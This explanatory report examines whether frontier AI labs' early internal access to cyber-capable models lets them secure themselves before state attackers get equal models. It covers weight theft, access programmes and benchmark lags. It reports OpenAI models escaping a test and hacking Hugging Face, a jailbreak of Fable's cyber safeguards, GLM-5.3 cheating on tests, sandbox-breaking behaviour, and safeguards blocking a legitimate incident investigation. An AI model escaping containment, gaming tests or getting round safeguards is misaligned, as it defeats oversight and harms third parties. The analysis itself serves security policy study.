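# Does early access to the strongest AI models put frontier labs ahead of state attackers?

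## What is the head-start argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They can use a new model internally for some time before customers get access to it. The newest models are getting better at finding software flaws, and state attackers (hacking groups that governments run or back) want both the models and the know-how behind them. According to the head-start argument, a lab that has the stronger model first can find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before state attackers have anything comparable.

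### What a lab has that a state wants

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. In a closed model, the lab keeps the weights to itself and customers can use the model only through the lab's own service. Every request passes through the lab's computers, so the lab can apply safeguards such as refusing requests, filtering answers, monitoring use and banning accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, and the developer can't monitor those users or refuse their requests.

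Someone who steals the weights of a closed model therefore gets the model without the safeguards. The US research organisation RAND (2024) concentrated on weights for this reason, and because they hold the results of everything that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less for running a model on a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Those are 2024 prices, but they show how much a thief saves by not having to train the model. The size of the weights helps the defender a little, since a file of several terabytes is easier to notice being copied out than a document.

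Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, that stolen weights give a thief a working model straight away, while stolen training code and methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To benefit from a method, the thief needs computing power, data and engineers, which a rich state has and a criminal gang usually doesn't. Methods are also harder to protect, because some of the most valuable ones are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

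A state could also learn from a lab's internal plans which model is coming, when, and what the lab thinks the model can do. It could then estimate how much time it has. Plans can leak by accident. In spring 2026, a misconfigured publishing system exposed Anthropic's draft announcement of its Mythos model two weeks before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

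### The evidence that states go after AI firms

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that China-linked groups were behind more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms from April 2025 to March 2026.

That number covers the whole technology sector, and AI labs are a small part of it. CrowdStrike claims in a press release headline that China steals AI capabilities it can't build, but in its longer account it only infers from Beijing's wish for technological self-sufficiency that AI is "likely" a high-value target. The company also gives a figure of 47 percent for a single North Korean group, Famous Chollima, but this doesn't conflict with the first figure because it counts only operations in which a person works by hand inside the victim's network. That group gets its people into remote IT jobs under false identities, mainly for the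 money. CrowdStrike sells protection against all of this, which is a reason to trust its counts more than its headlines.

Fewer cases involve AI companies directly. In 2024 a suspected China-based group that OpenAI calls SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI employees. The malware could have taken screenshots and copied out data, but OpenAI said its existing controls stopped the attempt (Fortune, 2024). The same year, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also mentions that case.

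Companies can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without breaking in, by training a weaker model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that US intelligence and security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models since 2024, likely with their government's awareness. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

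None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. That is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### How strong the attackers are

RAND grades attacks on a five-level scale of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and outside help behind a single operation. Each level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a defence that should stop such an operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales in July 2026.

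| Attack level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops them |
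| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

A top state operation at OC5 has a hundred times the staff and a thousand times the budget of a criminal syndicate at OC3, and it does a different kind of work. Attackers often get in through a software flaw. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to do something the software should not allow. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to repair it.

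Criminals can earn well from old flaws. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, which from 2015 to 2018 exploited flaws that researchers had identified by 2012. It had reportedly made its creators $5.9 million by 2018. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) describes criminals as having fewer resources than states and being less likely to use novel methods. A leading state, by contrast, can keep several zero-days in widely used software at once. Once it has paid to find them, it can use one in another operation at little extra expense, although each use risks giving the flaw away.

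States can also give their hackers legal cover, intercept communications networks, bribe or blackmail employees, and place candidates in jobs. Of the 38 routes to stolen weights that RAND listed, eight were likely feasible only for the upper two levels, OC4 and OC5. This range of methods limits how much a code-reading model can help a lab, because an attacker who bribes an engineer doesn't need a software bug.

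The scale rates individual operations, and one government may run attacks at several levels. States also work through private firms. In August 2026 the FBI traced break-ins at the Federal Reserve, the US Senate and NASA to a Chinese company that sold what it took to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). Beijing denies that it engages in hacking.

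RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the required measures might take years. Its experts disagreed most about this end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. These scales are also harder to use now because they are based on people and money and don't account for AI. Ten criminals with a strong model would still be rated OC3, even if they could do work that would have taken a larger team in 2024.

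### The argument, premise by premise

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes the danger that a head start is meant to prevent. An attacker who gets an advanced model before defenders do could find zero-days in a major operating system and use one to build a self-spreading attack. If defenders get the model first, they can fix the flaw first. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this reasoning. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, and it compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but cures nobody. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes early access to Mythos as a head start for selected defenders.

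Applied to a lab's own security, the argument has five premises. Each comes with the later question, or questions, that test it.

1. The lab has the stronger model first. How early do labs have their strongest models, and who shares the access?
2. State attackers cannot get an equal model for some months. How far behind are the models that anyone can download? Which models do state hackers actually use? Will the gap last? Can skilled state operators make up for a weaker model?
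3. The model finds the weaknesses that matter, meaning those a state attacker would otherwise have used. If defenders search with the stronger model first, what is left for attackers to find?
4. The lab fixes these weaknesses in time. How quickly do the flaws that a strong model finds get fixed, and is the head start long enough to secure a lab?
5. No attacker is already inside. Does a stronger model remove intruders who are already there?

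A lab could meet all five conditions and still be worse off if its new model attracts more capable attackers or creates new ways to break in. The head-start argument therefore also depends on whether holding the strongest models makes a lab harder to defend.

The five premises must all be true for the argument to work. Somebody who gave each an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about 33 percent. They aren't independent, though, because an intruder already inside the lab might copy the new weights as soon as training ends, and then state attackers wouldn't have to wait for an equal model either. The premises can also be partly true. A lab that finds and fixes half of its serious weaknesses makes attackers work harder, but an agency that needs only one weakness could still use one of those that remain.

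### How much time the lab gets

The timing can be put into a simple sum, with every term in months:

usable time = internal lead + lag − the lab's delay in putting the model to work − what attackers recover through skill and tooling

The internal lead is the time between when the lab first has the capability and when it releases the model to anyone outside. The lag is the measured time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) estimates the lag at four to seven months, and Ee and Kraprayoon estimate it at about eight.

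The two subtractions are harder to measure. The first is the time a lab's security staff need after training ends to connect the model to the company's code and networks, check its findings and decide what to repair first. The second is the number of months attackers can take off the gap by knowing what to ask of a weaker model and building good scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

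As an invented example, suppose the internal lead is two months and the lag is six, the lab takes one month to get going, and skilled attackers recover three months of the lag. The lab then has four usable months. If it instead takes three months to get going and the attackers recover five, it has none. Whether a positive result is enough depends on how long the repairs take. Four months may be plenty for fixing flaws in the lab's own code, but it is far too short for the SL5 measures that RAND expected to take years.

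The lag is also only a proxy for how far behind state attackers are. A government might have a better model than any its country's companies have published, which would make the true gap shorter. Or its hackers might use the closed model through ordinary accounts and get past the safeguards, which would leave labs with only their internal lead.

The calculation counts the lab's delay in using a new model but omits the attackers' delay, so it understates the lab's head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that attackers must choose a target, get access, stay in and avoid discovery. With an equal model, they would still be some way from a successful theft.

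### A lab's own systems and everyone else's

People often use "defenders" for two very different groups. A lab defending itself can find and repair flaws in its own code, change its network, or cut off access without needing anyone else to act, and it can use the whole internal lead to do it.

Protecting everyone else involves more organizations. A software maker has to write and test a fix, and then network owners such as hospitals, banks and water utilities have to install it without interrupting their service. They have reason to be careful, and Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted airports around the world. These defenders also start later, because they have to wait for the lab to share the model or report what it found.

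*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a large share of companies can't improve their defences quickly enough to matter. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that model access alone won't help these "trailing-edge" organisations without funding and staff. In an announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, Anthropic said that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while it expected models to advance substantially within months.

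So evidence about one group doesn't settle the question for the other. Slow patching in hospitals doesn't prove that a lab can't secure itself, and securing the lab does little to protect hospitals. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes a useful rule that anyone who claims restricting a model gives people more time should name those people and say what protection they can put in place by when.

The two groups overlap because a lab depends on operating systems, cloud services and open-source packages that it didn't write. RAND counts attacks through suppliers among the main routes to a lab's weights. When a lab's model finds a flaw in this software, the lab may have to wait for the supplier's fix, though it can take the affected machine offline in the meantime.

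## How early do labs have their strongest models, and who shares the access?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline. The *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, dates the first widespread use by staff to 24 February 2026. Before that, Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. On 7 April, six weeks after staff got it, Anthropic announced the model and offered it only to selected organisations.

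Those six weeks overstate the internal lead, because some outsiders had the model before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that many partner organisations had already been using Mythos Preview for "several weeks". If that means at least three weeks, Anthropic had the model to itself for at most three weeks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated an early version in March. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, written just after the leak, describes cybersecurity users as already having access.

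The six weeks may be too short for two other reasons. First, some staff must have worked with the model before 24 February, because Anthropic saw signs of its strength during training, and a security team could have joined them. Second, sharing the model with Apple or the Linux Foundation didn't give it to a state attacker. Ordinary customers first got a model of that class in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with extra safeguards, more than three months after its own staff had started using one.

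### Later models, with fewer dates

The dates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are less complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the "critical" level of the company's safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter controls, so staff were already using the model. OpenAI began rolling it out to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after that statement.

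The true lead was probably longer. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other only as an "even more capable" model that OpenAI had not released. If the second model was Astra, OpenAI had it more than seven weeks before its first customers did.

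Anthropic released its newest models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, on 9 November. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested them before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The date Anthropic first used them internally is not public.

| Model | First use inside the lab | First outside access | Release | Lead that the dates support |
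|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first widespread use) | By March, for partners and testers | 7 April, selected organisations only | Three weeks or less before partners had it, six before the announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public, but before 7 August | Not public | From 3 September, selected customers first | At least 27 days before the rollout |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Not public | Testers before release, dates not public | 9 November, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved organisations | Unknown |

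The head start should be counted from the day a lab's security staff first ran the model against the lab's own code and network, but none of these dates is that day. It could be weeks after general staff access or some time before it.

The labs' own safety measures now also affect the lead. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. He also said Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A later release gives the lab more time alone with a model, but limits on staff use reduce what it can do with that time.

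CyberScoop's headline describes the six-week delay as a delay to a model's release, which looks like a mistake. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI, Anthropic moved pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. That holds back a future model but doesn't affect the lead on the models Anthropic already has.

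Outsiders are also getting access earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", people from other organisations who have access much like an employee's. CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Because the evaluators are there to check the models, their access doesn't give customers the capability, but it does mean the lab has to secure more people's access.

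Rivals can also shorten a lab's lead. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that "many other" AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was nearly there by then. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, it had released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, 2026). Amodei says US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A state attacker who can't get Mythos may be able to get a model nearly as capable from another company, if it can get past that company's safeguards.

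### The version the lab has and the version customers get

A lab's staff can also have a different version of the model. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards and that customers can't buy. It used this version for some of its risk tests of Mythos Preview. A security team could use the same version on the lab's own network without having requests refused.

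Since June, Anthropic has sold its top model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers block high-risk cyber work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and writing exploits. When Fable blocks a cyber request, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Organisations have to apply for Mythos.

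These filters also block some legitimate work, and Anthropic has been loosening them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust.

It is harder to say how much the restricted model adds. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that others had already found and published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them and Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, found 81.3 percent, so Mythos missed about 190 and Opus about 340. But Anthropic turned off Opus's safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer would get less out of Opus than its score suggests. Both models' training data may also have covered some of these flaws, which would make the scores a poor guide to how well the models find new ones.

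OpenAI uses similar methods. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes blocking answers, sending suspicious requests to a less capable model, and passing cases on for enforcement. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

So a state hacker with an ordinary account may have access to the newest model but not to its best hacking abilities. That would extend a lab's head start well past the release date, for as long as the safeguards hold. In June, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails on cyber tasks (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a reliable jailbreak of Fable could give the public much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

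### Who gets in early

"Differential access" means giving defenders better access to advanced AI than attackers, to tilt cybersecurity towards defence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed it in May 2025 in *Asymmetry by Design*, and Ee and Kraprayoon say they coined the term there. *Asymmetry by Design* also proposed small, trusted coalitions between AI developers and organisations whose software many others depend on, giving Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples.

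Eleven months later, all three were launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The similarity is striking but doesn't prove that Anthropic took the idea from the report. The other partners were Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

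The list includes Google, whose DeepMind division competes with Anthropic to build the strongest models. Anthropic gave this rival its best model for finding bugs either weeks before the public learned of the programme or, at the latest, on the same day. It had a practical reason to share the model. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run much of the software and cloud computing that other companies, including AI labs, rely on, so when they fix a flaw, no lab has to defend against it.

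By June, the programme's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. By late August, Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5 and offering $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

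In October, Anthropic replaced the invitation list with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved into the "Specialized Access" tier. Claude Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through a product that scans their code for flaws. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved government security teams on Amazon's cloud service for the US government (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Within eight months of the announcement, any qualifying security team could request a model that had been limited to about 50 organisations.

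OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would give qualifying defenders tiered access to enhanced capabilities, through a programme that became Trusted Access for Cyber. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt describe it as less restricted than Glasswing because it admits independent security professionals as well as companies. Members get models tuned for security work, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI said in its Astra launch announcement that it would use a programme called Daybreak to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards. It gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

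Each new member also gives spies another possible route to the model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that a restricted model is a high-value target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. Anthropic says that new Glasswing partners must meet its security requirements before they get access. An intruder in a partner's network could send requests to the model under the partner's name. This would be far less damaging than stealing the weights, since Anthropic could close the account once it noticed, but until then the intruder could use a stronger model than the public can.

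### When the safeguards stopped a defender

The break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen to a defender outside the right access programme. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring that uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine noise. To work out what the attacker had done, its security team had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial services. Its requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face doesn't name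 the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also meant that the team didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

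David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded from this that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." He has an interest in that view because his company's business is hosting open models. Sherman makes a narrower argument that is easier to support, which is that a US ban on Chinese models would have taken away the tool an American company used to defend itself.

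Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It doesn't mention having applied to Anthropic's or OpenAI's programmes for vetted defenders, which exist partly to prevent this problem. Approval in advance might have solved it, but many organisations won't think of applying until they are under attack, when they have no time to do it.

The case is weak evidence of whether GLM-5.2 can compete with Mythos at finding unknown flaws, because sorting through a log is a different and probably easier job. But unlike everyone else, Anthropic's and OpenAI's security teams can have the safeguards on their own company's models lifted, so they wouldn't have been stuck in the same way.

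### Should labs restrict access at all?

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that they shouldn't. In its view, attackers will get strong models whatever American companies do, so restrictions mainly delay the banks, hospitals and utilities that weren't selected. It also objects that large, well-known companies get access first, and that developers will put their effort into pleasing regulators instead of building better products. One of its examples is the June export order. The government wanted to keep foreign nationals away from Fable and Mythos, but defenders in the US lost access too.

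R Street argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank has the advantage because it can continuously scan its own source code and fix what it finds, while the attacker has to work from outside. This argument is good for software that a company writes and keeps private, but weaker for open-source software, where both sides can read the code. It also assumes that the bank has people to make the repairs.

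The evidence that attackers already have equal models is thinner. R Street relies on a test by Aisle, a startup that sells help with fixing software flaws. All eight open-weight models in the test detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and finding the flaw there is much easier than searching an entire operating system for it. R Street also cites a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and the older, publicly available Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, and it acknowledges that the difference is not insignificant.

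R Street's case is in tension with itself. If downloadable models match Mythos, a hospital outside the programme can download one too and loses little by being left out. If they don't match it, keeping Mythos from the public does hold attackers back. R Street could reasonably reply that defenders gain more from a stronger model, because an attacker may succeed with a single flaw that a weak model can find, while a defender wants to find every flaw. How much this matters depends on how many flaws only the strongest models can find.

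Ee and Kraprayoon accept the criticisms that restricted access divides organisations into haves and have-nots, slows the spread of useful products, and makes claims about a model's abilities hard for outsiders to check. They still think the time gained is worth these drawbacks, because models are currently much better at finding flaws than at producing safe repairs.

R Street's open market also wouldn't give trailing-edge organisations the staff and funding that Ee and Kraprayoon say they lack. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which means many defenders couldn't afford to use it widely even with access. They want the government to help pay for tools built on cheaper models and for staff to install them.

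Anthropic's stated goal is also broad access. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to allow a general release. It released Fable 5 later that month, and the reported jailbreak followed within weeks.

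## How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

The filters on Fable and Astra can't stop an attacker who downloads an equally strong model and runs it on private computers. A lab's head start therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. From July to November 2026, the British and American government testing institutes, several independent testers and Anthropic tested the leading open-weight models on cyber tasks. All were Chinese: DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Most testers who gave a figure in months put the best open model four to seven months behind.

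### Counting the months

Evaluators measure the lag in months by giving open and closed models the same tasks and plotting the scores against release dates. They draw a line through the best score any closed model had reached by each date, and find when that line first reached the open model's score. The lag is the time from that point to the open model's release. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post about general ability, uses one line for open models and one for closed, and measures the horizontal distance between them.

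This kind of lag measures how long ago closed models were as good as the open model is now, but the head-start argument depends on how long it will take an open model to match today's closed one. The two numbers are equal only if the lag stays constant.

Matching open models to closed ones also gives only a coarse estimate of the lag, because labs release models months apart. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so matching an open model to one rather than the other changes the estimated lag by two or three months.

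Evaluators with results from several benchmarks have to combine them before they can draw a single trend line. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a method based on item response theory, which comes from exam scoring. It uses which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has about a 91 percent chance. A difference of 120 points doubles the odds.

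### Short tasks and a 20-hour attack

The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks and on a long simulated attack.

The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

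GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February, which puts it four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The long test used The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) that imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older.

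V4-Pro did much worse on the range than on the short tasks. It did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the strongest closed models for cyber work. So V4-Pro must be more than seven months behind on the range, and AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

AISI treats range results as weaker evidence than short-task results because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls on a range because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long job organised. Better scaffolding could help with poor organisation, so range results may understate what skilled operators could do with the same model.

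In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the strongest models by six to ten months. That figure comes from internal tests of models released between January and September of that year, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed since.

CAISI, the American institute, also found a four-month lag, using different tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6 and well below that of the strongest closed models of the time. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 66 percent for Mythos Preview and 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

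### From a crash to a working exploit

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an exploit. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Early milestones include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run their own code on the target. There are 16 milestones, and a model's score is the share of all milestones it reaches.

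ExploitBench gives the model the flaw at the start, so it doesn't measure the ability to find one. In CAISI's July report, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent, Opus 4.8 38 percent and GLM-5.2 21 percent.

Later that month, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. GLM-5.2's score had been about three points lower in CAISI's own report, so small differences between models on this benchmark don't mean much.

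The difference in code execution was much larger. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. A model can therefore reach a third of the milestones without producing any exploits of the most serious kind.

On The Last Ones, a test with a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten runs.

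One success in ten attempts is too little data for a precise success rate, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* rightly notes that the run proves Kimi K3 could finish under test conditions, but doesn't show how reliably it could attack real companies. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to.

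The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3. Its place on their overall cyber scale is also less certain than the other models', because it depends on ExploitBench alone. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

### Did GLM-5.3 catch up with Mythos Preview?

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and testers disagree about how strong it is. The company trained the model to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards.

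In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two. But if Z.ai used the ordinary version of Fable 5, Anthropic's filters may have lowered Fable 5's score.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, draw on Anthropic's own tests to argue that attackers now have access to models as capable as Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

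Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so on this measure an open-weight model caught up in four to five months. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a dangerous open model strengthens its case for restricted releases. But it was also admitting that a free model did about as well as one it had kept from the public. Anthropic's other results were less dramatic. On its own exploitation benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

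Government testers also found a clear improvement. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model and reportedly put the lag at about four months. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

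Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking ability, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks against simulated networks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once each, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Closed models began the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. The lag could be shorter if GLM-5.3 matches a later closed model.

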